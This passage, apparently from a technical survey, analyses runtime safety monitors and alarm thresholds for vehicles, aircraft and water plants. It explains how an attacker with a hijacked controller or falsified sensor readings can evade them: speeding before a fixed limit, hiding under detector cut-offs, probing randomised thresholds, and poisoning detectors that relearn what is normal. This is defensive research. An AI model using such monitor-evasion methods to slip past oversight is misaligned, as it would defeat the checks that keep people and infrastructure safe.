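
An attacker who has taken over the untrusted controller can exploit the fixed 2-metre limit by speeding up before the vehicle reaches it, without falsifying any reading or changing any setting. The computed limit prevents this attack because speeding up also makes the monitor trigger earlier. If the vehicle's top speed is 3 metres per second, a fixed limit of 3.75 metres would prevent it too, but a slow vehicle would then stop 3 metres short of every shelf it approached. The computed limit gives the same protection with far fewer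 needless stops.

The formula assumes a constant speed during the half-second reaction time, but a hostile controller can accelerate in that time, so the formula needs a correction. A vehicle travelling at 3 metres per second that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared can cover 1.75 metres in that half second and reach 4 metres per second. It then needs another 4 metres to stop, so the limit should be 5.75 metres.

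The computed limit also assumes a braking rate. If an attacker wets the floor and halves the grip, the stopping distance at 3 metres per second rises to 6 metres, but the computed limit stays at 3.75 metres.

The computed limit also depends on a speed reading, which the fixed limit does not need:

| True speed | Reported speed | Fixed limit of 2 m | Computed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s | Stops 1.25 m short | Fires at 0.75 m and stops at the obstacle |
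| 3 m/s | 3 m/s | Hits it at 2.6 m/s | Fires at 3.75 m and stops at the obstacle |
| 3 m/s | 1 m/s | Hits it at 2.6 m/s | Fires at 0.75 m and hits it at 3 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 3 m/s | Stops 1.25 m short | Fires at 3.75 m and stops 3 m short |

(A practical limit would add a margin, so that the vehicle doesn't stop touching the obstacle.)

When the sensor reports 1 metre per second and the true speed is 3, the computed limit is 0.75 metres, which the vehicle covers in a quarter of a second. It hits the obstacle at full speed before the brakes engage, a worse result than with the fixed limit. Even a reading that is 10% too low, 2.7 metres per second, gives a limit of 3.17 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 1.5 metres per second. An attacker could hide an error of that size from any residual check with a threshold above 0.3 metres per second.

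The computed limit also does not prevent forced stops. An attacker can cause them by falsifying a high speed or by using the hijacked controller to drive at obstacles repeatedly. The fallback keeps the vehicle safe, but the vehicle does no useful work. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the attacker can start again immediately. If a person has to reset the system first, one attempt puts the vehicle out of service until someone arrives.

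### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to fighter aircraft. F-16s have carried it since 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a terrain profile from a digital map, plus a safety buffer. If the path cuts into the buffered terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. A fixed minimum altitude high enough to allow recovery from a steep dive would trigger the manoeuvre constantly, because fighters often fly low on purpose.

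The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. They measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, so an attacker who could provoke one might remove the protection from many later flights.

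The best-documented rescue by Auto GCAS took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The system rolled the aircraft level and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force and its partners have since begun fitting the system to the F-35A, seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is set to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

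NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that Auto GCAS needs digital flight controls, but Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid. Taiwan asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018 and still did not have it when another F-16 crashed into the sea in 2026. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the 2026 crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS depends on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

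This record covers unconscious pilots and equipment faults, with little about attackers. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The last rule prevents a broken navigation unit from making the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. But an attacker who could fake a subsystem failure could use that rule to disable the protection. An attacker could also change when the system acts by altering the terrain map or the position reading.

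### Recoverable regions assembled at runtime

A single recoverable set calculated for all conditions has to suit the worst of them, so the fallback takes over too early in the others. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Whether the fallback can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends.

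Before deployment, a computer divides the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each range, it examines small blocks of conditions, each covering a span of headings and distances from the path. It keeps a block only if it can prove that, from any starting point in the block, the fallback keeps the system within 1 metre of the path and brings it to a small central region where the fallback is stable. This took about 100 minutes per fallback setting on a laptop.

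While the robot drives, the monitor repeats four steps every 50 milliseconds:

1. It estimates the bend by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints.
2. It looks up the stored regions for all the bends the robot may meet during a recovery, and keeps the conditions that belong to every one of them.
3. It predicts the robot's condition a short time ahead if the robot obeys the untrusted controller.
4. It allows the command if the predicted condition lies inside the region, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

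These steps took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so the monitor easily kept up.

The monitor had to predict further ahead on the real robot than in simulation. In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as the proofs, the researchers reversed the controller's steering for three seconds. The simulated robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path, although the monitor predicted only one 50-millisecond step ahead. With the same setting, the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres. When the monitor predicted half a second ahead, the robot still exceeded the limit in 3 of 129 interventions. At three quarters of a second, all 70 interventions succeeded, and the robot stayed within 0.69 metres of the path.

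The real robot behaved differently from the equations, and the longer prediction compensated by making the fallback take over sooner. The researchers found a sufficient margin by testing one crude fault, reversed steering. A deliberate attacker could search for the commands whose effects the model predicts least accurately, and containing such an attacker might require a larger margin.

An attacker could also target the waypoints. In one test, the planner redrew the path, the estimated bend jumped, and the fallback took over briefly and unnecessarily. An attacker who can edit the route could cause such jumps on purpose. The estimate also smooths over many waypoints to suppress noise, which can make an abrupt bend look gentler than it is. An attacker could use such bends to make the monitor select too generous a region.

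### Shields that adapt to new obstacles

A stored region works only for conditions the designers anticipated. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that has no map and senses only a small square around itself. The robot's shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, has to change whenever a new obstacle appears. Designers cannot prepare a shield for every arrangement of obstacles, because even a coarse grid divides the square into 400 cells, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

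They instead prepare one small shield for each cell, listing the actions that are safe if that cell is blocked. This took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. When the robot detects obstacles, the program combines the shields for the blocked cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

The combination can contain dead ends. One obstacle may rule out turning left and another may rule out turning right, which leaves the robot with no safe action. The program removes every such condition, then every action that could lead to one, and repeats this until no dead ends remain. The remaining conditions form the recoverable set for that arrangement. The program also treats everything outside the visible square as blocked, so the robot never relies on unseen ground being clear.

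Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and several seconds per step on a personal computer, up to five times faster than calculating a new one from scratch. The simulated robot chooses an action every tenth of a second, so the shield would usually be too slow to control it in real time on that computer.

The reaction time in the stopping-distance formula includes computing time. For the warehouse vehicle at 3 metres per second, a delay of 4 milliseconds adds about a centimetre to the limit, while a delay of one second adds 3 metres. A more precise limit can therefore be more cautious than a simple one if it takes too long to calculate.

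The shield's proof covers every possible controller and any disturbance within stated bounds. In the model, an attacker who has taken over the controller cannot cause a collision with a visible obstacle. However, an attacker can cause a collision by hiding an obstacle from the sensors, or trap the robot by faking obstacles. In the experiments, the robot sometimes got stuck even without an attacker. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, so the proof does not cover a person stepping into the robot's path.

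### Estimating overall risk with ReSonAte

Stopping distance deals with one danger, but several conditions can combine to make a system unsafe. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *ReSonAte*, estimate the rate of collisions from all of them together. They start with a bow-tie diagram, which traces how a threat turns into an accident and which barriers stand in the way. In their simulated car, one threat is a pedestrian crossing the road. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. The second is an emergency brake that fires when the estimated stopping distance exceeds the distance measured by radar. For a single threat,

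collision rate = threat rate × chance that the network fails × chance that the brake fails.

The last two factors depend on present conditions. A blurred camera makes the network less reliable, and heavy rain adds noise to the radar. Suppose one threat appears per minute, the network fails 40% of the time and the brake fails 20% of the time. The estimated rate is then 0.08 collisions per minute. If blur raises the network's failure rate to 60%, the estimate rises to 0.12. If rain instead raises the brake's failure rate to 50%, the estimate rises to 0.20. Blur and rain together raise it to 0.30, so a car with a risk limit of 0.25 would stop only when both occurred.

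The limit on risk is fixed in this design, but the amount of rain the car tolerates depends on its camera. The warehouse trigger can work the same way, by subtracting the stopping distance from the measured distance and firing when the result reaches zero. The threshold stays at zero, but anyone who can influence the inputs can still change where the vehicle brakes.

Hartsell and colleagues compared their estimates with the number of collisions in 608 simulated scenes with varying weather and camera faults. The changing estimate fitted the results clearly better than a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, even though the constant came from the true average of the same scenes. The estimates tended to be too high above about one collision per minute. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the detectors that supply its inputs added about 0.2 seconds.

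Those detectors have fixed thresholds of their own. The detector for covered cameras reports a problem only when connected black pixels fill more than 15% of the image, so an attacker who covers 14% leaves that part of the estimate unchanged.

Multiplying the failure chances also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Failures caused by weather and random faults may be close to independent, but an attacker can make both barriers fail together. In the hypothetical example, if the attacker disables the brake without being detected whenever the network fails, the true rate is 0.40 collisions per minute while the estimate stays at 0.08.

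### Faults are not attackers

Jäger and colleagues, Corsi and colleagues, and Hartsell and colleagues tested faults, newly found obstacles and bad weather, but none tested an attacker who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, came closer to simulating an attack, because the faults they injected resemble the commands a hijacked planner might send. In a driving simulator, the faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its fuel allowance, often without driving dangerously. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

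The researchers then added mission requirements to the conditions the monitor checks, and had it predict whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after each command. Mission success rose to 73%, and entries into restricted areas fell from 31% of runs to 15%. The prediction took only 0.08 milliseconds per step. These results show that an attacker can do a lot of harm inside a recoverable set that omits the operator's mission requirements, and that a broader definition can prevent some of it. But the faults followed a preset schedule. An attacker who knew how far ahead the monitor predicted could choose commands whose harm appeared only later, so 73% is not an estimate of mission success under deliberate attack.

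Mathematical proof is therefore the strongest evidence that these thresholds protect against an attacker who controls only the commands. A proof that covers every command also covers malicious ones, to the extent that the model matches the machine. The proofs are much weaker against false readings. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, earlier guarantees for this architecture assume that the monitor's error is either zero or random, which is not true of an error introduced by an attacker.

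## Thresholds scheduled or randomised against an attacker

Changing the limit on a timetable did not help in the water-tank example, because an error did the same harm at any time. In many systems, though, the harm depends on the time of day. For example, contaminated water reaches more people at breakfast time than at three in the morning. In such systems, a scheduled threshold can help even if the attacker knows the schedule. A randomised threshold relies on the attacker not knowing which limit is in force, though they may know the possible limits.

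### Tightening the limit when damage is greatest

Suppose an attack on a hypothetical plant does 2 units of damage per hour during the quiet half of the day (hours 1 to 12) and 10 units per hour during the busy half (hours 13 to 24). The monitor has three settings:

| Setting | Hours of damage before it catches an attack | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.20 |
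| Loose | 5 | 0.05 |

If the defender keeps the medium setting all day, the attacker strikes in the busy half and does 30 units of damage. The defender has 4.8 false alarms a day.

Now suppose the defender uses the loose setting for hours 1 to 11 and the tight one from hour 12 onwards. An attack in the busy half lasts one hour and does 10 units of damage. An attack in the quiet half can last up to five hours, but at 2 units an hour it also does at most 10. An attacker who knows the whole schedule still can't do more damage by choosing when to strike. The schedule cuts the worst-case damage by two thirds and adds 0.3 false alarms a day. Running the tight setting all day would give the same protection, but with 8.4 false alarms a day instead of 5.1.

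The schedule has to tighten the threshold an hour before the busy period begins. If it tightened the threshold at hour 13, when the busy period begins, an attack begun at hour 9 would do four hours of damage at the quiet-period rate and one hour at the busy-period rate, a total of 18 units.

### The water-network game

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* treats the choice of schedule as a game played over one day. The defender first commits to a threshold for every hour. The attacker sees all of them, picks the most damaging hour to start, and continues until the detector raises an alarm. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one side commits and the other responds.) The defender wants to minimise

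loss = *C* × expected false alarms + *C*d × number of switches + damage before detection,

where *C* is the cost of investigating a false alarm and *C*d the cost of changing the threshold once.

With 24 hours and 24 possible detection delays, there are about 10³³ schedules, too many to try one by one. The algorithm instead sets a cap on damage and finds the lowest-cost schedule under which no attack can exceed it. It works backwards from the last hour. At each hour it uses only how long ago an undetected attack could have started and the previous threshold, which it needs in order to add the cost of any switch. It repeats this using each damage total an attack could produce as the cap, then picks the cap with the lowest sum of damage and cost. The defender runs the algorithm in advance, so it does not slow the monitor.

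The researchers took the damage in each hour from a typical daily curve of water demand and counted each false alarm as a loss of 8. The best fixed threshold catches an attack after six hours. The attacker's best reply is to start at hour 9, which does 99 units of damage and brings the defender's total loss to 181.86. If each change of threshold adds a penalty of 10, the best schedule cuts the damage to 39 and the total loss to 138.88. The schedule's advantage shrinks as the penalty rises and disappears once the penalty reaches 45.

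The hourly schedule printed with these results cannot be right. It omits hours 16 and 24, and it keeps the threshold so loose until hour 11 that the detector would catch nothing before hour 12. Damage for hours 9 to 15 is 99 in the fixed-threshold result, and damage for hours 13 and 14 is 39 in the scheduled result, so the other five hours account for 60. An attack begun at hour 9 would therefore do 60 units of damage minus the share of hour 15, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 39 unless hour 15 contributes at least 21. An attack begun at hour 1 would do still more. The totals may be correct and the schedule misprinted, but the discrepancy weakens the example as evidence.

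Three years later, the same team provided better evidence in *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection* (Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues, 2019). They used six weeks of real water-quality measurements from a US utility, taken every ten minutes. Neural networks predicted each measurement from the others, and a cumulative-sum test checked the prediction errors. In the simulated contamination attacks, the attacker chose the strength of the attack as well as its start time. A stronger attack does more damage per time step, but the detector catches it sooner. Against the fixed threshold, the second-strongest of six levels did the most harm.

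| Cost to the defender | Fixed, 2016 | Scheduled, 2016 | Fixed, 2019 | Scheduled, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 | 144 | 120 |
| False alarms and switching | 82.86 | 99.88 | 78.45 | 67.72 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 | 222.45 | 187.72 |

In the 2019 example, a false alarm cost 10 and a switch cost 1. The best schedule switches nine times, with thresholds ranging from 16.4 in the quietest hours to 0.4 at the morning peak. Subtracting 9 for the switches leaves a false-alarm cost of 58.72, or 5.9 false alarms a day, against 7.8 with the fixed threshold. The schedule therefore reduces the attacker's damage by a sixth and false alarms by a quarter. By the test of equal false alarms, this is a real improvement, though much smaller than the 2016 figures suggest.

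The advantage was also more sensitive to the cost of switching in 2019. It disappeared once a switch cost more than 1.35 times as much as a false alarm (a switching cost of 13.5), compared with more than five times as much in 2016. If a person has to reconfigure and check the detector at every change, a schedule with nine changes a day may not be worth having.

This gain comes from moving sensitivity to the hours when an attack would do the most damage, not from surprise, since the attacker in both games knows the schedule. Random faults, such as burst pipes, can happen at any hour. Against a mixture of faults and attacks, a schedule designed only for attacks still did almost as well as one designed for the mixture, because its sensitivity was low only in the hours when a fault does little harm. The schedule designed for the mixture did much worse against attacks alone, because it used some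 of its sensitivity on hours that an attacker would avoid.

### When the schedule is wrong

The defender has to know the damage curve in advance. If demand at the hypothetical plant rises three hours early, at hour 10, an attack begun at hour 8 does damage at the low-demand rate for two hours and at the high-demand rate for three before the tight setting detects it at hour 12. The total is 34 units, more than the 30 that the fixed medium setting would have allowed. An attacker who sets the monitor's clock back three hours gets the same result on an ordinary day.

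The curve also has to account for harm that may come later than the attack. In both water examples, the damage depends on demand at the time of the attack. But if contaminated water stays in a tank overnight and people drink it in the morning, night is a good time to attack, and that is when the schedule makes the detector least sensitive.

A more serious gap is that the schedule assumes every attack is caught after a known delay. Ghafouri and colleagues measured the average delay by simulating 1,000 attacks of constant strength at each threshold. A stealthy attack never sets off the test, so it has no detection delay to measure. In the long run, the test's allowance limits such an attack, but Ghafouri and colleagues kept the allowance constant all day. Their schedule therefore limits attackers who do their damage quickly and accept being detected, but barely addresses patient ones.

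They also tested the thresholds over 42 simulated days, and the defender's average loss came within about 4% of the calculated figure. This confirms the arithmetic more than the assumptions, because the simulations used the same damage curve. The test may also have reused training data, since the full dataset covers six weeks, or 42 days, and two thirds of it was used to train the predictor.

A schedule can also protect one requirement while leaving others exposed. In *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) describe their earlier work on thresholds that only tighten over time, designed to ensure that a controller settles quickly. They point out that an attacker can often let the controller settle on time and still violate some other safety requirement.

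### Keeping the limit secret

Schedules that focus on the most valuable targets can push attackers towards the next most valuable. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a security team that investigates only alerts about high-value systems. An attacker can then attack moderately valuable systems without trying to hide. Randomising the threshold makes it harder for attackers to plan this way.

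Suppose a monitor can use one of three limits, and the defender draws one at the start of each day:

| Limit | Largest damage it misses | False alarms per day | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 10 | 12 | 50% |
| Medium | 20 | 4 | 30% |
| Loose | 50 | 1 | 20% |

The attacker knows the table but not the day's draw. An attack that does 10 units of damage always gets through. One that does 20 gets through only under the medium or loose limit, which is half the time, so it averages 10. One that does 50 gets through a fifth of the time, so it also averages 10. Whatever the attacker tries, the expected damage is no higher than if the tight limit were always in force, and the defender averages 7.4 false alarms a day instead of 12.

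*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* derives this rule for any number of limits. If *I*₁ is the largest damage that the tightest limit in use would miss, and *I*ⱼ the largest that limit *j* would miss, the defender chooses the probabilities so that

chance that the limit is at least as loose as *j* = *I*₁ / *I*ⱼ.

An attack that aims for *I*ⱼ then has an expected payoff of *I*ⱼ × *I*₁ / *I*ⱼ = *I*₁. The game is "Bayesian" because the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal, such as which of several tanks to overfill, and has only a probability for each. The simple rule holds for a single known goal, and for several possible goals when the damage from each rises in the same proportion as the limit loosens.

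The paper also proves when randomising makes sense. The loosest limit reduces losses from false alarms compared with the second loosest, but misses larger attacks. If that reduction is greater than the expected damage from the largest attack the loosest limit would miss, the defender should always use the loosest limit. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which the defender randomises and neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

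The researchers tested this on a simulated system of four connected water tanks that checks its sensors every half second. In two of their three scenarios, the defender picks one of four limits at random. The limits give one false alarm per 1,000 checks (picked with 25% probability), 10,000 checks (15%), 100,000 checks (10%) and 1,000,000 checks (50%). The mixture gives a false alarm about every 3,750 checks, or 31 minutes, and most come from the tightest limit.

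In this example, the damage an undetected attacker can do is proportional to the threshold, which is proportional to the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A fixed threshold with the same rate of false alarms would therefore allow ln(3,750) / ln(1,000) = 1.19 times the attacker's expected damage under the mixture, so randomising reduces the expected damage by 16%. In the third scenario, where the defender also uses a tighter limit, the same calculation gives 19%.

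This improvement applies only to the average damage. Half the time the loosest limit is in force, and it misses attacks that do 68% more damage than the fixed threshold would allow. If the extra damage would burst a tank, an attacker who gambles on the loosest limit has an even chance of bursting it, while the fixed threshold would always prevent it. The fixed threshold can therefore be the better choice for a trigger that guards against a disaster, even though it allows more damage on average.

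### How probing erodes the secret

The guarantee depends on the assumption that an attacker who sets off the alarm gains nothing. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* calls this assumption strong and mostly beneficial to the defender. It is reasonable if the attack does harm only at its end and operators can undo its earlier effects.

But suppose the harm builds up and stays. The attacker can then increase the attack gradually until the alarm sounds and keep whatever damage it has done. With the three limits above, the average is

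0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 21 units.

A fixed medium limit would allow 20 units and raise 4 false alarms a day instead of 7.4, so randomising makes both figures worse against this attacker.

An attacker can also learn about the drawn limit by probing. If an attack that does 20 units of damage gets through, the attacker knows that the tight limit is not in force. The chance that the loose limit is in force rises from 20% to 40%, and the expected damage from continuing to 50 units doubles to 20. The equilibrium analysis leaves this out because it assumes a single attack, planned without feedback and finished before the next draw.

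How much an attacker can learn about a threshold depends partly on how visible the system's response is. An outsider may learn nothing from a silent alarm in a control room, but anyone watching a drone can see it turn back.

The defender can draw a new limit more often, so that what the attacker has learned soon goes out of date. An attack that needs the loose limit throughout has only a 4% chance of surviving two independent draws. However, each draw may mean reconfiguring a safety-critical plant, which is why the researchers assume that switches are rare. They suggest that the method suits factories that work in batches, with a new draw between batches.

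Past draws do not help the attacker predict the next one, provided the source of randomness is sound. An attacker who records many draws can estimate the probabilities, but the analysis already assumes the attacker knows them.

### Changing the system behind the limit

Random thresholds belong to a wider family called moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps changing something the attacker needs to know. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adds parameters that vary randomly over time to the control system itself. To stay hidden, an attacker has to send readings that match the monitor's prediction, which requires an accurate model of the system. Because the parameters keep changing, the attacker's model is always out of date and the false readings produce larger residuals. The paper derives lower bounds on the quantity the detector checks and concludes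 that the defence can detect even the stealthiest attacks.

Varying the plant or its sensors disrupts the attacker's model of the system, whereas a random threshold leaves that model intact and hides only one number. But such variation can also make the controller work less well, even when there is no attacker. A random threshold is outside the control loop, so engineers can design it separately from the controller.

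An attacker may also notice that the defence has moved, and can then stop and study the new settings before trying again. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) studies a defence that avoids constant changes by moving only after a detector has raised an alarm. In its experiments, an attacker could always detect the move when the defender had chosen it only to expose the attack. The defence therefore includes a second stage that also tries to keep the move hidden.

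### Thresholds chosen by reinforcement learning

Schedules and random draws need a model of the attacker's options. Koley and colleagues had a program learn its own rule through reinforcement learning, trying many actions to find which earn the highest reward. They trained three neural networks together in simulation. The first injects false data into the sensor readings and control commands, and is rewarded for pushing the system out of its safe region undetected. The second chooses the detector's threshold and how many recent residuals to combine, and is rewarded for catching attacks without raising false alarms. The third takes over the controls after an alarm and tries to return the system to its safe region.

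The detector network finishes training before the system goes into use and does not change afterwards, unlike a monitor that keeps learning from operating data. It is then a fixed formula that turns current readings into a threshold, although nobody has written the formula down in a form that an engineer could check.

The test used a simulated vehicle that follows a set path. After 3,000 training episodes, the network set the threshold at about 12 when there was no attack and lowered it during one. Koley and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.91 and an average false-alarm rate of 0.04, and show that a fixed threshold of 12 would have missed many attack attempts. The detector caught the attack before the vehicle had left its preferred operating region, so the third network never had to act.

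These figures are less impressive than they look. The vehicle checks its readings every tenth of a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.04 per check means about one false alarm every 2.5 seconds, far too many for a trigger that stops the vehicle. The detection rate also applies only to the moment when the attack disturbed the residuals most and was easiest to catch.

The thresholds themselves raise another doubt. At the start of the attack the network chose a threshold of 1 and combined four residuals. For a single sensor, the paper's own formula gives the chance that ordinary noise exceeds that threshold as

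e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) = 0.91.

A detector left at this setting would raise an alarm on 91% of checks with no attacker present. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the network lowers the threshold only during an attack. If the network can tell when an attack is under way, it is already detecting attacks, and the moving threshold only relays the result.

The network also bases its choice on readings that the attacker can falsify. During training it faced one opponent, which could see the current threshold and adapted as the network did. A real attacker who obtained a copy of the finished detector, which no longer adapts, could train a new opponent against it and search for false readings that keep the threshold at 12.

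## Thresholds learned from recent data

Formulas and schedules can adjust a threshold only for changes their designers expected. To handle other changes, many monitors keep re-estimating the normal range from the data they collect. Each reading a monitor accepts slightly shifts the threshold for later readings, so an attacker can move the threshold by poisoning the data, without access to the monitor's settings.

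### Why monitors relearn what is normal

A system's operating conditions change as parts wear, seasons change and operators give it new tasks. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point to two datasets collected from the same testbed at different times. Conditions had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

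A hypothetical pump's motor draws 20 amps when new and 22 after two years of wear, with a normal variation of 1 amp either way. A fixed upper limit has to be 23 amps from the first day, or the worn pump will cause false alarms. A monitor that allows 1 amp either side of a recent average has an upper limit of 21 amps for the new pump and 23 for the worn one. At first, the learned limit leaves an attacker less room to raise the current unnoticed. Unlike the fixed limit, though, it moves with the readings, so an attacker who raises them gradually can push it past 23 amps.

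A sensible monitor learns only from readings that raise no alarm. This forces the attacker to go slowly, but it doesn't stop the attack.

### How far an attacker can drag an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how slowly the attacker has to go. Their detector averages past data points to get a centre, and flags any new point that is more than a fixed radius away from it. The accepted region therefore moves with the centre. The attacker knows the detector's current state and can add data but can't alter or delete any, like someone who sends requests to a web server.

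The attacker's best move is to place every new point exactly one radius from the centre, in the direction of the planned attack. That is as far out as the detector will accept. If the detector started with *n* points and keeps everything, each attack point has less effect than the one before, because the average covers more and more data. After *i* attack points, the centre has moved by at most

ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii.

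If the detector uses a window of fixed size *n*, each attack point moves the centre by 1/*n* radii, and the total shift is

*i*/*n* radii.

(The second formula is exact if the detector makes room for each new point by discarding one equal to the current average. It holds on average if the detector discards a point at random.)

Suppose the attacker wants the monitor on the new pump to accept 24 amps. The centre has to move from 20 to 23 amps, which is 3 radii. With *n* = 1,000, this takes about 19,100 readings (1,000 × (e³ − 1)) if the monitor keeps them all, but only 3,000 with a fixed window. At one reading a minute, the attack takes 13 days if the monitor keeps all readings and 50 hours with a fixed window.

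Keeping all past readings is safer, but it defeats the purpose of relearning. After two years of steady wear, the average of all readings would be no higher than 21 amps and the upper limit no higher than 22. At least half of the worn pump's normal readings would then raise an alarm.

The table compares how long an attacker needs with how long the monitor needs to follow a genuine change, if the change is small enough for the monitor to accept the new readings.

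| Data in the average | Attack readings for a shift of 3 radii | Readings to follow 90% of a genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, starting from 1,000 readings | 19,100 (13 days) | 9,000 (6 days) |
| Everything, starting from 100,000 readings | 1.9 million (3.6 years) | 900,000 (1.7 years) |
| Window of 1,000 | 3,000 (2 days) | 2,300 (1.6 days) |
| Window of 100,000 | 300,000 (7 months) | 230,000 (5 months) |

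With a fixed window of any size, this attack takes only about 1.3 times as long as the monitor needs to follow a genuine change. If a designer sets the monitor to adapt within two days, an attacker can move it a long way in about the same time.

Keeping all past data also helps much less against attacks that look nearly normal. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web exploit against real web traffic and found that the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. To shift the region by 0.18 radii, an attacker needs 180 points if the detector uses a window of 1,000 points and 197 if it keeps everything.

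They also tried a rule that seems harder to exploit, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour so that the window stays varied. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster than under the simpler rule when the data had many dimensions. On the real web traffic, with a window of 250 requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the window.

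### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

The outlook is much better for the defender if honest data keep arriving. Suppose the attacker supplies a share *v* of all new points and the centre has already moved by *D* radii. An attack point pushes the centre out by 1/*n* radii, and an honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *v* = (1 − *v*) × *D*, so the expected shift never exceeds

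*v* / (1 − *v*) radii.

If twenty identical pumps feed one shared monitor and the attacker controls one of them, *v* is 5% and the limit is about 0.053 radii, or 0.053 amps. The limit doesn't depend on how long the attack lasts or on the size of the window. The window size affects only how soon the centre reaches the limit. To move the centre by 3 radii, the attacker would have to supply 75% of the data.

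For the web exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In their simulation of an exploit with a calculated share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They argue that such shares would be very expensive to reach on a busy website.

An attacker who has compromised a machine may be able to alter its monitor's training data without extra effort. If the monitor learns from one electrical current sensor and the attacker controls that sensor, the attacker supplies all the training data, and the limit on how far they can shift the threshold disappears. Extra sensors may not help because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, related sensors usually have the same location and protection, and often the same supplier. A monitor shared by twenty pumps must also accept a wide enough range of readings as normal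 to cover the differences between the pumps, which gives every attacker more room to act undetected.

### Experiments on water-plant detectors

Many modern industrial detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a short code and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the detector raises an alarm when the difference between the readings and the reconstruction exceeds a fixed threshold. Retraining changes which readings the network can reconstruct, and therefore which readings trigger an alarm, even though the threshold stays the same.

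Two studies from 2020 tested whether an attacker could exploit this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both used data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector but could falsify readings from only selected sensors. The controller and the detector received the same falsified readings, and the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The attacker also had to keep the retrained detector from raising alarms on normal data.

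The simpler of the two attack methods works by interpolation:

1. The attacker starts from a normal signal and moves it halfway towards the planned attack.
2. If the result would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step.
3. If not, the attacker feeds it to the detector, which retrains on it.
4. The attacker repeats this from the new position until the planned attack no longer raises an alarm.

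The other method calculates how each change in the false data would alter the retrained network, which takes longer to compute.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried two poisoning methods to hide ten attacks recorded at the plant. Neither could hide any of them at full size. The researchers could hide four after scaling them down, though one of these needed no poisoning because it was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. They concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to poison because the sensor readings are physically related.

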